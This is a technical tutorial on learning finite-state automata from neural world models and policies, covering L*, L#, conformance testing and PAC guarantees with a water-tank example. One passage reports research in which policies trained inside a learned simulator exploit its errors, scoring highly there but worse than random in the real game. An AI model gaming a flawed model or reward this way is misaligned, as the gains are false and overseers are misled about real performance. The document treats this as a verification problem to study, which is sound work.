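# Automata learning from queries and sampled traces of neural dynamics models

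## Neural simulators, policies and the automata learned from them

Automata learning methods build a finite-state model, called an automaton, of a system from its observed behaviour. For each state, a rule determines how the automaton responds to an input and which state comes next. Edward Moore, E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin laid the foundations between the 1950s and the 1980s. Engineers have since used these methods to recover models of network protocols and embedded controllers, and more recently researchers have applied them to neural networks.

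A trained network is a long list of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them what the network will do after a given sequence of inputs. An automaton with a dozen states, by contrast, fits on a page, and an algorithm can check every path through it. But the automaton is learned from a finite number of observations, and the network will later receive input sequences that nobody tried. What an automaton obtained by sampling shows about the network, and what it leaves unverified, depends first on what the learner observed. The literature uses the term *system under learning* for the black box whose behaviour the learner models, and with neural networks that box must be identified carefully.

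### Simulators and policies

A *neural simulator*, also known as a neural dynamics model or world model, predicts what an environment will do next. In the general form given by *False Prophets* (2026), a paper on the security of such models, the network takes the history of observations and actions, $(o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_t)$, and a chosen action $a_t$, and predicts the next observation. A user can append the prediction to the history, choose another action and run the network again, for as many steps as desired, without taking any of these actions in the real environment. A transformer rereads the history at each step, while a recurrent network summarizes it in a hidden state, a vector of real numbers that it updates with each new input.

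A *neural policy* takes an observation, or a history of them, and returns an action.

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a neural simulator and a policy for a car-racing game. They recorded 10,000 runs of a car under random control, then trained one network to compress each video frame into 32 numbers and a second, recurrent network to predict the next 32 numbers from the current ones, the action and its hidden state. The two networks together had about 4.8 million parameters. The policy was a single linear layer with 867 parameters that read the compressed frame and the recurrent network's hidden state and returned values for steering, acceleration and braking. It scored 906 ± 21 over 100 random trials, where an average of 900 counts as solving the game. The policy could then drive without the game, inside the simulator's own predictions, which Ha and Schmidhuber called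 a dream.

### The tank

Most of what follows needs only a much smaller example, a neural simulator of a water tank of depth $n$. The tank has levels $0$ to $n-1$, starts empty, and takes two inputs, *fill* and *drain*. A fill raises the level by one, unless the tank is at level $n-1$, in which case the level stays the same and the output is "alarm". A drain lowers the level by one, or leaves it unchanged if the tank is empty. Every step that doesn't output "alarm" outputs "ok". The output never includes the level, so an observer has to infer it. Suppose for now that the network reproduces all this exactly.

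One can learn an automaton of the simulator alone. The learner supplies fills and drains and records "ok" or "alarm".

One can also learn an automaton of a policy alone by supplying observations and recording the policy's actions. For a policy that fills after "ok" and drains after "alarm", the automaton has a single state, because the policy reacts only to the latest observation. The learner can supply observations that no tank would produce, such as an alarm at the first step.

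One can also learn an automaton of the closed loop, with the policy acting on the simulator. The policy picks every action, so the experimenter can vary only the starting conditions and any added disturbances. With $n = 4$ and no disturbances there is exactly one run: three fills with "ok", a fill with "alarm", and then drain/ok, fill/ok, fill/alarm repeated indefinitely. Once the tank has filled up, the water never falls below level 2, so the automaton does not describe draining an empty tank and would not reveal a simulator defect there. *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (Muškardin, 2024) makes a similar distinction for reinforcement learning (training by reward), where automata can model either the environment or the agent's behaviour in it.

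None of these automata describes a real tank. The simulator may be wrong, and an automaton that matches it perfectly has the same mistakes. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018) reports on policies trained inside a learned simulation of a shooting game, where the score is the number of steps the agent survives. In one version of the simulation, policies reached the maximum of 2,100 steps most of the time but then did worse than a random policy in the actual game. Such policies tend to reach states far from the training data, where the simulator's predictions are wrong.

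*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) puts the gap in exact terms. Write $J_T(\pi)$ for the expected discounted reward that policy $\pi$ collects when the environment follows the transition model $T$. Two models $T$ and $T'$ are *exploitable* if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi),$$

so that the better policy in reality is the worse one in the simulator. One might hope for a simulator that blurs some differences between policies without ever reversing one. The paper proves that, with finitely many states and actions and with policies that may change over time, no such simulator exists, except for one that gives every policy the same value. Either the two models rank all policies alike, or they contradict each other somewhere. The theorem concerns rewards and not automata, but the consequence carries over: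 anything one proves about an automaton of the simulator needs a separate argument before it applies to the world.

### Machines with states

A *trace* is a finite recorded sequence of inputs and the outputs they produced, for example fill/ok, fill/ok, drain/ok. The types of automaton below differ in what they assign to a trace.

A *deterministic finite automaton* (DFA) accepts or rejects each input sequence. It has a finite set of states $Q$, a finite set of inputs $I$, a start state, a transition function $\delta: Q \times I \to Q$ and a set of accepting states. It accepts a sequence if reading it ends in an accepting state. For the tank with $n = 4$, a DFA with five states accepts exactly the input sequences that never set off the alarm. It has one accepting state for each level and a rejecting state, which it enters when the alarm goes off and never leaves.

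A *Moore machine* gives each state an output from a finite set $O$, instead of a yes or no, through a function $\lambda: Q \to O$. The four-level tank needs five states here too, because level 3 has the output "ok" after a normal fill and "alarm" after a refused fill, and a state can have only one output.

The output of a *Mealy machine* depends on both the state and the input, $\lambda: Q \times I \to O$. Now four states are enough. The machine can be drawn as four circles in a row, numbered 0 to 3 with 0 as the start, and eight arrows. Arrows marked fill/ok run from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, and arrows marked drain/ok run back the other way. Circle 0 has a loop marked drain/ok, and circle 3 has a loop marked fill/alarm.

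The minimal Mealy machine of a tank of depth $n$ has $n$ states. From level $k$, the first alarm comes on fill number $n-k$, so any two levels give different outputs under some run of fills and cannot be merged. Putting outputs on the transitions often saves states. Muškardin's standard illustration, a coffee machine, takes three states as a Moore machine and two as a Mealy machine. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) learns a probabilistic Mealy machine from robot trajectories, with the phases of a task as its states, and then uses the machine inside the robot's policy as a high-level planner. The automaton is therefore part of the policy rather than an outside description of it.

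A *Markov decision process* (MDP) models a system with random outcomes. For each state and input, it gives a probability distribution over next states. In the labelled form that automata learners use, each state also has an output, called its label. *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a faulty coffee machine that, after a coin and a button press, delivers coffee with probability 0.8 and resets itself with probability 0.2.

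Most learning algorithms for MDPs also require the MDP to be *deterministic labelled*. *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2012) defines this as having one fixed start state and, for each state $q$, input $i$ and label $o$, at most one state $q'$ with label $o$ that has a positive probability of following $q$ under $i$. "Deterministic" refers to the labels, since the next state is still random. These conditions ensure that the trace reveals which state the system is in. The coffee machine meets them because "coffee" and "init" are different labels.

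The tank fails this condition if its valve sometimes sticks. Suppose one fill in ten, at random, adds no water, and the simulator outputs only "ok". After a single fill the tank may be at level 0 or level 1, and the trace does not show which because both have the label "ok". An algorithm that assumes deterministic labels will treat the two levels as one state and estimate probabilities for a mixture of them. If the simulator output the level instead, each random outcome would have its own label and the condition would hold.

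### Properties and model checking

A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens. Any run that violates it has a finite beginning after which every continuation also violates it. "Two alarms never come in a row" is a safety property of the tank.

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) expresses requirements on sequences by adding the operators "next" ($\bigcirc$), "eventually" ($\Diamond$), "always" ($\Box$) and "until" to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". The tank property becomes $\Box(\text{alarm} \Rightarrow \bigcirc \neg\text{alarm})$, which means that whenever there is an alarm, there is none at the next step.

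Not every LTL formula is a safety property. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) describes an office robot that must never enter the conference room while it is occupied and must eventually visit the break room. The first rule is a safety property, but the second is not, because no finite trace can violate it when the robot may still visit the break room later. A learner sees only finite traces, so safety properties are the natural ones to work with.

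*Model checking* explores all possible executions of a finite model, and either confirms that a property holds or returns a run that breaks it. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) give the steps for Mealy machines and safety properties in *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking*. They write the property as a DFA that accepts the permitted sequences of inputs and outputs, then swap its accepting and rejecting states so that it accepts the forbidden ones. They also rewrite the Mealy machine as a DFA and run the two DFAs side by side. If no reachable combination of states is accepting, the property holds. This last check takes time linear in the size of the combined automaton.

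For the tank, the DFA needs to track only whether the latest output was an alarm and whether two alarms have already occurred in a row. The search goes from level 0 to level 3, then finds an alarm on the fourth fill and another on the fifth, so the property fails for the simulator alone. For the closed loop with the policy described earlier, the search goes through five combinations of level and latest output, returns to one it has already visited, and ends without finding a violation.

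A run that breaks the property in a learned model is only a prediction until the system under learning reproduces it, when it becomes a *violation*. A property confirmed on the learned automaton holds for every input sequence the automaton can receive, whatever its length, but it extends to the network only as far as the two agree. *Falsification* searches for an input that makes the system break the property, without trying to prove that there is none.

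For an MDP, the result is a range of probabilities because the outcome depends on how the inputs are chosen. Mao and colleagues call a rule for choosing them a *scheduler*, and compute the highest and lowest probability of a property over all schedulers. The faulty coffee machine delivers coffee within two steps with probability at most 0.8. The probability that it eventually delivers coffee ranges from 0, under a scheduler that never presses the button, to 1, under one that keeps inserting coins and pressing the button.

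### What the learner needs

According to Muškardin, a learner that experiments on a system needs two operations: a *reset*, which brings the system back to the same initial state, and a *step*, which feeds it one input and returns the output. Resetting a network protocol may mean rebooting a device. Resetting a neural simulator means restoring the hidden state to its starting value or clearing the history, which is exact and takes almost no time. A policy on a physical robot is much harder to reset exactly and quickly.

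The answers must also be repeatable, so that the same inputs after a reset give the same outputs. Many simulators don't meet this requirement as built. Ha and Schmidhuber's network, for example, returns a probability distribution over the next compressed frame, and the simulation samples from it. Always taking the most probable value makes the answers repeatable, but the learner then models a system in which rare events no longer occur. Restarting from a fixed random seed at each reset also makes them repeatable, but the output at step seven then depends on the seventh random draw, so the automaton may have to count steps. A third option is to keep the randomness and learn an MDP, which requires running each input sequence many times.

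Finally, the inputs and outputs must come from finite alphabets, preferably small ones. The racing car's controls and the 32 numbers of each compressed frame are continuous, so a *mapper* translates between the learner and the system, for instance by turning a range of pressures into the symbol "high". Muškardin notes that when the alphabets are too large, a learner that experiments keeps finding new differences and never finishes, while a learner that works from logs tends to return the logs themselves as a tree. Even with small alphabets, a network with a real-valued hidden state may have no exact finite-state equivalent.

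Automata learning can be active or passive, depending on how the learner gets its traces. In *active* learning, the learner chooses the inputs. The best-known algorithm, Angluin's $L^*$, runs input sequences until the results determine a *hypothesis*, the automaton it currently proposes. In *passive* learning, the learner generalises from traces that someone else has recorded, usually by state merging, which joins points in the traces whose continuations look similar.

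Passive learning works where no one can experiment, but its result can be no better than the logs. If the logs come from the policy that drains only after an alarm, no trace drains an empty tank. A passive learner must omit that transition or guess it, while an active learner can observe it in a single run that starts with a drain. Mao and colleagues state that their passive method assumes that whoever chooses the inputs keeps using all of them, and that the length of each recording does not depend on what happens in it. Logs from reinforcement learning often break both assumptions, because a trained policy tends to repeat certain actions and episodes stop when the agent fails. Mao and colleagues do allow a recording to stop at a final state with its own label, so a distinct "failed" output fixes the second problem, but the first has no such simple fix.

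In active learning, the learner may choose sequences that no policy would produce, and much of the resulting automaton may then describe the simulator in regions where its training data were thin. It is also unclear when the learner should stop. Pellen and colleagues point out that one can never be sure of a model learned from a black box without a strong assumption, such as a known bound on the number of states, and they consider such assumptions typically unrealistic. A tank of depth 100 gives "ok" to every sequence of fewer than 100 inputs, so these sequences cannot distinguish it from a one-state machine that always gives "ok".

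## Learning a Mealy machine by asking questions

Active automata learning began with the problem of learning sets of strings. *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) describes a learner that questions a teacher to find a DFA accepting exactly the set of strings the teacher has in mind. In a *membership query*, the learner asks whether a string belongs to the set. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a DFA and asks whether it is correct. If it isn't, the teacher returns a string that the DFA classifies incorrectly. Angluin's algorithm, $L^*$, always terminates with the correct DFA.

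A membership query returns only yes or no, which gives little information about a system that emits an output at every step. Tappler, Aichernig and Bloem (2019), in *Model-Based Testing IoT Communication via Active Automata Learning*, describe how Shahbaz and Groz kept the structure of $L^*$ for Mealy machines but replaced membership queries with *output queries*. Let $\lambda_M(\sigma)$ be the sequence of outputs that machine $M$ produces when it reads the input sequence $\sigma$ from its start state. If $M$ is the system under learning, the teacher answers an output query for $\sigma$ with $\lambda_M(\sigma)$. The teacher answers an equivalence query for a hypothesis $H$ with "yes" if $\lambda_M(\sigma) = \lambda_H(\sigma)$ for every $\sigma$, and otherwise with a *separating word*, a sequence $\sigma$ for which the two differ.

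The learner needs both output queries and equivalence queries. For example, suppose a keypad with ten digits outputs "open" after one six-digit code and "closed" otherwise. A Mealy machine with six states describes it, one for each number of correct digits entered so far. With output queries alone, the learner may have to enter a million codes. If it uses an equivalence query to propose a one-state machine that always outputs "closed", the teacher has to reply with a sequence that contains the code. Nobody can answer equivalence queries for a neural network, so in practice tests replace them. This section assumes a perfect teacher, which makes it easier to see where the uncertainty arises.

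### The observation table

$L^*$ keeps the answers in an *observation table*. Each row belongs to a *prefix*, an input sequence that takes the system from its start state to some later state. Each column belongs to a *suffix*, an input sequence that tests how the system behaves from there. To fill the cell for prefix $s$ and suffix $e$, the learner resets the system, runs $s$ followed by $e$, and records the outputs produced during $e$. If two prefixes have identical rows, the system has behaved identically after both of them on every suffix tried so far.

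The upper part of the table holds a set of prefixes $S$, which at first contains only the empty sequence $\varepsilon$. The lower part holds every member of $S$ extended by one input. The initial suffixes are the single inputs. The algorithm below is the version for Mealy machines from Muškardin's thesis, with Angluin's consistency check made explicit.

1. Fill the empty cells with output queries.
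2. Check that the table is *closed*, meaning that every row in the lower part also occurs in the upper part. If one doesn't, move its prefix up, add that prefix's one-input extensions to the lower part, and go back to step 1.
3. Check that the table is *consistent*, meaning that if two prefixes in $S$ have equal rows, their extensions by the same input also have equal rows. If some input $i$ and suffix $e$ break this, add $i$ followed by $e$ as a new column, which tells the two prefixes apart, and go back to step 1.
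4. Build the hypothesis. Each distinct row in the upper part becomes a state, and the row of $\varepsilon$ is the start state. From the state of $s$, the input $i$ leads to the state whose row equals that of $s \cdot i$, and the output comes from the cell for $s$ and $i$.
5. Ask an equivalence query. If the teacher returns a separating word, use it to extend the table and go back to step 1.

Closedness gives every transition a destination, and consistency ensures that it has only one.

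Versions of $L^*$ differ in how they use the separating word. Angluin's original adds all the word's prefixes to $S$. Others add suffixes of the word as columns. Rivest and Schapire add a single suffix, which they find by binary search.

### The tank with four levels

For the neural simulator of a tank with levels 0 to 3, the first table has the rows $\varepsilon$, F (fill) and D (drain) and the columns F and D. None of these runs raises the water above level 2, so all six cells contain "ok". The table is closed and consistent, and it gives a hypothesis that has one state with two loops, fill/ok and drain/ok, and never outputs an alarm.

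The teacher returns the separating word FFFF. The hypothesis gives four times "ok", and the tank gives "ok" three times and then "alarm". The learner adds the suffixes FF, FFF and FFFF as columns (F is already there). In the column FFF, the row of $\varepsilon$ now has three times "ok", but the row of F ends in "alarm", because after one fill the tank needs only three more to overflow. No row in the upper part matches the row of F, so F moves up. FF and FFF follow for the same reason. The finished table, with o for "ok" and a for "alarm", looks like this:

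| Prefix | F | D | FF | FFF | FFFF | State |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\varepsilon$ | o | o | oo | ooo | oooa | 0 |
| F | o | o | oo | ooa | ooaa | 1 |
| FF | o | o | oa | oaa | oaaa | 2 |
| FFF | a | o | aa | aaa | aaaa | 3 |
| *lower part:* D | o | o | oo | ooo | oooa | 0 |
| FD | o | o | oo | ooo | oooa | 0 |
| FFD | o | o | oo | ooa | ooaa | 1 |
| FFFD | o | o | oa | oaa | oaaa | 2 |
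| FFFF | a | o | aa | aaa | aaaa | 3 |

The learner reads off the states and transitions and gets the machine with four circles in a row, which the teacher accepts. The output never included the water level, but the learner has reconstructed it from the number of fills needed to set off the alarm.

The consistency check was never needed here, because the upper part never contained two equal rows. Angluin's original treatment of FFFF does need it, because it puts F, FF, FFF and FFFF into $S$ and keeps only the columns F and D, which makes the rows of $\varepsilon$, F and FF equal. But one more fill after $\varepsilon$ leads to the row of F, while one more fill after FF leads to the row of FFF, which has an alarm. The learner therefore adds the column FF, which separates FF from $\varepsilon$ and F. A second inconsistency, between $\varepsilon$ and F, then makes it add the column FFF.

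Rivest and Schapire's method finds the place in the separating word where the hypothesis goes wrong. It splits the word in two, replaces the first part with the prefix of the state that the hypothesis reaches there, and runs the result on the system. For a one-state hypothesis this prefix is always $\varepsilon$. The alarm does not sound with two fills removed (FF) or one removed (FFF), but it does with none removed. The error is therefore in the first step, where the hypothesis puts the tank in the same state after one fill as when it is empty. The suffix FFF distinguishes the two, and adding it as a column is enough to tell all four levels apart.

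### Why the hypothesis never has too many states

If two prefixes have different rows, the system gives different outputs for some suffix depending on which prefix came first. The outputs would be the same if both prefixes led to the same state, so different rows mean different states. A system with $n$ distinguishable states therefore can't produce more than $n$ different rows.

Once the table has $n$ different rows, each state has its own row. A row in the lower part can then match only the row of the state its prefix reaches, so the transitions are correct. A wrong hypothesis therefore always has fewer than $n$ states. Each separating word leads to at least one new distinct row, so the teacher can reject at most $n-1$ hypotheses.

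The evidence for the states is therefore much better than the evidence for the arrows between them. For any two states in the hypothesis, the learner has recorded two runs that prove them different, but it places an arrow based only on finding no difference in the columns tried so far. In the tank's table, the drain arrow from state 3 goes to state 2 because FFFD and FF agree on five suffixes. If the network had a defect that made ten drains in a row set off the alarm once the tank had ever been full, the table would look the same and the arrow would be wrong. Only the teacher could reveal the defect, with a word that fills the tank and then drains it ten times.

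The number of output queries depends on three quantities: the number of inputs $k$, the number of states $n$ and the length $m$ of the longest separating word. With Rivest and Schapire's method, $L^*$ needs

$$O(kn^2 + n \log m)$$

output queries in the worst case. The table has at most $kn+1$ rows, and each of the at most $n-1$ separating words adds a column, which gives the first term. The second comes from the binary searches. According to University of Oxford's *DFA learning*, a set of notes on Angluin's algorithm, the total is polynomial in the number of states alone if the teacher always returns a shortest separating word.

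Real tests rarely find the shortest counterexample. If a test of 1,000 inputs overflows a deep tank, binary search needs about ten queries to analyse it, while a method that tries every position needs about a thousand. But the suffix that binary search finds may still be hundreds of inputs long, and the learner then has to run it for every row. Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues therefore also count individual inputs in *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (2021). The best known bound on that count is $O(kmn^2 + nm\log m)$.

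These counts matter more when the system responds slowly. Muškardin reports that learning a three-state model of MQTT, a messaging protocol for small devices, took about 260 seconds, while his software learns a simulated machine with 2,000 states in about one second. Among neural simulators, a small recurrent network takes almost no time per step, while a large video model may need seconds.

### Trees in place of the table

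Many cells in the tank's table are unnecessary. The column FFF alone identifies every state, but the learner fills the other columns for all nine rows. Later algorithms try to ask only the necessary questions.

One way is to replace the table with a *discrimination tree*, an idea that goes back to Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani. Each inner node contains a suffix, each branch an answer to that suffix, and each leaf a known state. To find where a transition leads, the learner starts at the root, runs the transition's prefix followed by the node's suffix, and follows the branch for the answer it gets. It repeats this at each node until it reaches a leaf, which gives the matching state, or gets an answer that has no branch, which means the state is new. With FFF at the root, the tank's tree has four branches and four leaves, so one run per transition is enough.

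TTT, an algorithm by Malte Isberner, Falk Howar and Bernhard Steffen, builds on this tree and removes long suffixes. When a long separating word adds a suffix of several hundred inputs to the tree, TTT looks for a shorter replacement, made of one input followed by a suffix already in the tree. The irrelevant inputs of a random test then don't reappear in every later query.

$L^\#$, the algorithm of Vaandrager and colleagues, does without any separate structure for suffixes. It stores all runs in an *observation tree*, whose nodes are the input sequences tried so far and whose edges carry the recorded outputs. Two nodes are *apart* if some input sequence, recorded from both, gave different outputs. Nodes that are all apart from each other form the *basis*, and their successors outside it form the *frontier*. The algorithm repeats four rules:

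- If a frontier node is apart from every basis node, it joins the basis as a new state.
- If a basis node has no recorded transition for some input, run that input.
- If a frontier node could still match two basis nodes, take a sequence that separates those two and run it from the frontier node. The answer must differ from at least one of theirs.
- If every input has been tried from every basis node and no frontier node is apart from the whole basis, build a hypothesis, compare it with the tree, and ask an equivalence query if they agree.

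On the tank, $L^\#$ first runs F and D, proposes the one-state machine, and receives the counterexample FFFF. This run shows that all four levels differ. After no fills, three more fills give "ok, ok, ok", and after one fill they give "ok, ok, alarm". After two fills the alarm comes on the second input, and after three it comes on the first. So F, FF and FFF join the basis without another query. The learner then runs the three missing drains and, if it uses FFF each time, needs one more run for each of the five frontier nodes, for a total of ten output queries.

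$L^\#$ terminates because each rule application increases a number that cannot exceed $\frac{1}{2}n(n+1) + kn + (n-1)(kn+1)$, which is 45 for the tank. This number combines the basis size, the number of recorded transitions and the number of pairs of basis and frontier nodes known to be apart. $L^\#$ has the same worst-case bound on output queries as TTT and $L^*$ with binary search.

Vaandrager and colleagues also compared the algorithms in practice, on models of bank cards and of the network protocols SSH, TCP and TLS. They repeated each experiment 100 times and answered equivalence queries with random tests. The largest model, BitVise, an implementation of SSH, has 66 states and 13 inputs. The averages for it are:

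| Algorithm | Equivalence queries | Output queries while learning | Inputs while learning | Inputs and resets, tests included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $L^*$ with binary search | 17 | 14,090 | 223,860 | 2.66 million |
| TTT | 42 | 3,977 | 43,145 | 2.74 million |
| $L^\#$ | 33 | 4,499 | 44,794 | 2.48 million |
| $L^\#$, adaptive | 39 | 2,404 | 26,910 | 2.99 million |

The adaptive version chooses each probing input based on the preceding outputs, so one run can rule out several states. It needs about 2.8 output queries per transition, compared with 16 for $L^*$. Counting only the learning phase, the newer algorithms are clearly better.

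The last column looks quite different because the tests that stand in for equivalence queries take more than 90% of the effort with every algorithm. $L^*$ does better there than TTT and the adaptive $L^\#$, and it needs far fewer equivalence queries, presumably because its superfluous cells work as extra tests and find some states by accident. But $L^*$ doesn't always do better. On a Linux TCP client with 15 states, it needed about 57,000 inputs and resets in total, while TTT needed about 46,000. Vaandrager and colleagues conclude that all the algorithms perform very similarly when they include the tests. The observation tree also takes up memory. Their prototype failed on a benchmark with 3,410 states and 78 inputs, for which the tree would have needed about 25 million nodes.

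### When the same question gets two answers

If a simulator samples its predictions, two different rows no longer prove that there are two states, so the argument about the number of states fails.

Both kinds of mistake are easy to produce with the tank. Suppose the learner uses the columns F, D and FFF and is finding where a drain from level 2 leads. It runs FFD followed by FFF, which should give "ok, ok, alarm" for the last three inputs. If one of these last three fills adds no water, the outputs are "ok, ok, ok", and the learner draws the arrow to level 0 instead of level 1. Worse, a garbled output can make the learner add a state that doesn't exist. If the row of D has "ok, alarm, ok" in the column FFF, it matches no other row, and the learner adds a fifth state.

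*Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning* (Ferreira, Henry and colleagues, 2023) defines a *conflict* as a new answer that contradicts an earlier one in a way that no model of the intended type can reproduce. For example, if FFFF ends in "ok" in one run and in "alarm" in the next, no Mealy machine fits both. Ordinary learners cannot undo a decision, so after a conflict they have to rebuild their table or tree from scratch. If they have not stored the answers, they also have to run all the queries again.

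One can sometimes remove the variation before it reaches the learner. Tappler and colleagues did this with five MQTT brokers, the servers that pass messages between clients. They waited a fixed time for replies, recorded silence as a separate output, and sorted the messages each client received alphabetically, because their order can vary. But MQTT restricts the order of some messages, and a model learned from sorted messages can't show whether a broker follows those restrictions.

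The usual remedy is to repeat each query and keep the majority answer. This works if each query has a correct answer that noise only occasionally hides, but a sampled simulator may not have one. For example, the tank's valve may stick on one fill in ten. At depth 4, the first three fills all work in 73% of runs, so most runs of FFFF end in an alarm. At depth 8, the first seven fills all work in only 48% of runs, so most runs of eight fills end without an alarm. The majority answer then describes a tank that holds more water than the real one, and more repetitions make this error more likely. Some variants of $L^*$ for such systems learn the probabilities themselves.

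Conflict-aware learning, the framework of Ferreira and colleagues, assumes that some wrong answers will get through and reduces the work needed to correct them. A component called the *Reviser* sits between the learner and the system. Only the Reviser runs the system, and it stores all results in an observation tree outside the learner. When the learner asks a query, the Reviser looks in the tree first and runs the system only if the answer isn't there. When a new result contradicts the tree, the Reviser corrects the tree and restarts the learner. The learner then repeats its queries, but it gets most answers from the tree without running the system again.

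The Reviser can correct the tree by either of two rules. The *most recent* rule replaces conflicting results with the new one. If the tree records that FFFF ends in "ok" but a new run of FFFFD gives an alarm at the fourth fill, the Reviser deletes the old fourth step and everything recorded after it, and keeps the first three fills and all other branches. This suits a system that changes while the learner is working, such as a network still being trained. The *most frequent* rule keeps the result that has occurred most often, which suits random noise. With either rule, the framework can choose the last hypothesis as the final model or the one that the learner proposed most often.

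Ferreira and colleagues tested this on 36 models of real systems, with 4 to 66 states, and added noise by replacing individual inputs or outputs with random ones. They ran $L^*$, TTT, $L^\#$ and Kearns and Vazirani's algorithm, each with and without conflict-aware learning, and repeated queries between 5 and 30 times. In more than 18,000 experiments of 100 runs each, conflict-aware learning found the correct model in 95.5% of cases, compared with 79.5% for the ordinary set-up with majority voting. Conflict-aware learning was also the most efficient way to learn a correct model in 70% of the experiments. Most of the gain came from needing fewer repetitions.

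The strength of the noise is unclear because the description of the experiments gives the probability that a symbol is noisy as 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1, but the results give it as 0.01%, 0.05% or 0.1%. A run of 20 inputs is undisturbed about 12% of the time at a probability of 0.1 and 98% of the time at 0.1%. All the experiments used the most recent rule, so they did not test the most frequent rule, which seems a better match for a sampled network. Each system also had a correct Mealy machine underneath the noise, so the experimenters could compare the result with it.

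None of the four algorithms did consistently better than the others under noise, whatever the model size or number of repetitions. Ferreira and colleagues attribute this to the random tests, in which chance affects the results more than the choice of algorithm does.

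## Replacing the equivalence query with tests

In practice, a *conformance test* replaces the perfect teacher. A program generates a finite suite of input sequences, and the learner runs each one on both the system and the hypothesis. Any sequence on which the outputs differ is a separating word. If there is none, learning stops.

No finite test suite can prove that the hypothesis and the system are equivalent. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026), in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*, note that for any finite suite, one can construct a Mealy machine that passes it and still differs from the hypothesis. For example, if the hypothesis never sounds the alarm, a deep enough tank is such a machine. By itself, a passed suite shows only that the hypothesis and the system agree on the sequences that the learner and the tests ran, as *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* (2026)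 describes. Any stronger claim needs an assumption about the future inputs, the size of the system or its internals.

When $L^*$ learns a tank of depth 10 from an exact neural simulator, its first hypothesis is the one-state machine that never sounds the alarm. The shortest word that separates this machine from the tank is ten fills in a row.

### Random words

The simplest test generator draws every input uniformly from the alphabet. In what Muškardin calls a random-word oracle, the length of each test is also random, between a minimum and a maximum that the user sets. In a random walk, the test instead stops with a fixed probability after each input. Neither version uses the hypothesis to choose tests, and passing them guarantees only that the hypothesis agrees with the system on the words tested.

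For the tank, the length of the words matters more than their number. Only one of the 1,024 possible words of length 10, ten fills in a row, sets off the alarm, so a hundred random words of that length find it about 9% of the time. But a random sequence of fills and drains takes 110 steps on average to reach its first alarm, so one random word of 1,000 inputs, which uses as many steps as the hundred short words, almost always finds it.

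Longer words don't help much with the six-digit keypad code, because a random 1,000-digit word has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing it. Systems with states they can't leave are also hard to test with random words. If the simulator output "failed" forever after someone drained an empty tank, the half of random words that start with a drain would reveal nothing new after that first step. Muškardin names both kinds of system as typical failures of random sampling, but reports that random tests are often good enough, especially for small models.

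### The PAC schedule

A rule for the number of random words turns this into a guarantee. Franz Mayr and Sergio Yovine used it to extract automata from recurrent networks. The user fixes a probability distribution $D$ over words and defines the error of a hypothesis as the probability that a word drawn from $D$ is a separating word. The user also chooses a tolerated error $\varepsilon$ and a tolerated risk $\delta$. The learner then tests hypothesis number $i$ on

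$$m_i = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i \ln 2\right)$$

words, drawn independently from $D$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the hypothesis that finally passes has an error of at most $\varepsilon$. The usual name for this is a *PAC guarantee*, for "probably approximately correct".

If a hypothesis has an error above $\varepsilon$, it agrees with the system on a random word with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and on $m$ random words with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. With $m = m_i$, this bound equals $\delta/2^i$. The probability of ever accepting such a hypothesis is therefore at most $\delta/2 + \delta/4 + \ldots = \delta$. Later hypotheses need more tests because their bounds are smaller. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each hypothesis needs about 69 more test words than the one before.

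The formula contains neither the alphabet size nor the number of states, so the schedule is practical for any network that answers quickly. But the guarantee covers only words drawn from $D$.

With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, the first hypothesis for the tank is tested on 530 words. If $D$ is the uniform distribution over words of length 10, the machine that never sounds the alarm passes all the tests with probability $(1023/1024)^{530}$, or about 60%. This is consistent with the guarantee, because the machine's error is 1/1024, about a tenth of what the user agreed to tolerate. A model checker would then confirm that the alarm never sounds, even though ten fills in a row would set it off.

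To catch this fault reliably, the user has to set $\varepsilon$ just below 1/1024, which requires testing about 5,400 words for the first hypothesis. A tank of depth 20 with words of length 20 would require about 5.6 million.

The error can also be much larger in use than under $D$. An operator who only fills the tank always produces the separating word, so the hypothesis is wrong on every run. If each word is at most $c$ times as likely in use as under $D$, the error in use is at most $c\varepsilon$. Here $c$ is 1,024 and the bound is 10.24, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Muškardin warns that a PAC guarantee can create a false sense of security when the sampled words don't match how people use the system.

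When only one property matters, sampling can focus on it. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) combines $L^*$ with random sampling to check whether a network accepts only words that a given specification allows. This approach found misclassified inputs faster than sampling alone.

### Complete suites and the bound on states

Another way to get a guarantee is to assume something about the system instead of its inputs. Kruger and colleagues call the set of machines that the system might be the *fault domain*. A test suite is *complete* for a hypothesis if every machine in the fault domain that passes the suite is equivalent to the hypothesis. A complete suite is *k-complete* if the fault domain contains all machines with at most $k$ more states than the hypothesis.

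The best-known construction is the W-method, which Chow and Vasilevskii developed in the 1970s. Its basic guarantee, according to *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026), is that if a system passes the tests and has no more states than the specification, it gives the same outputs as the specification on all of the infinitely many possible inputs, and the test suite grows only polynomially.

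To allow for extra states, the user states a maximum $m$ for the number of states in the system. If the hypothesis has $n$ states, then $k = m - n$. Each test consists of four parts, run one after the other:

1. a sequence that leads to some state of the hypothesis,
2. one further input,
3. a middle part of up to $k$ arbitrary inputs,
4. a sequence from the *characterization set* $W$, which contains, for any two states of the hypothesis, a sequence that gives different outputs from them.

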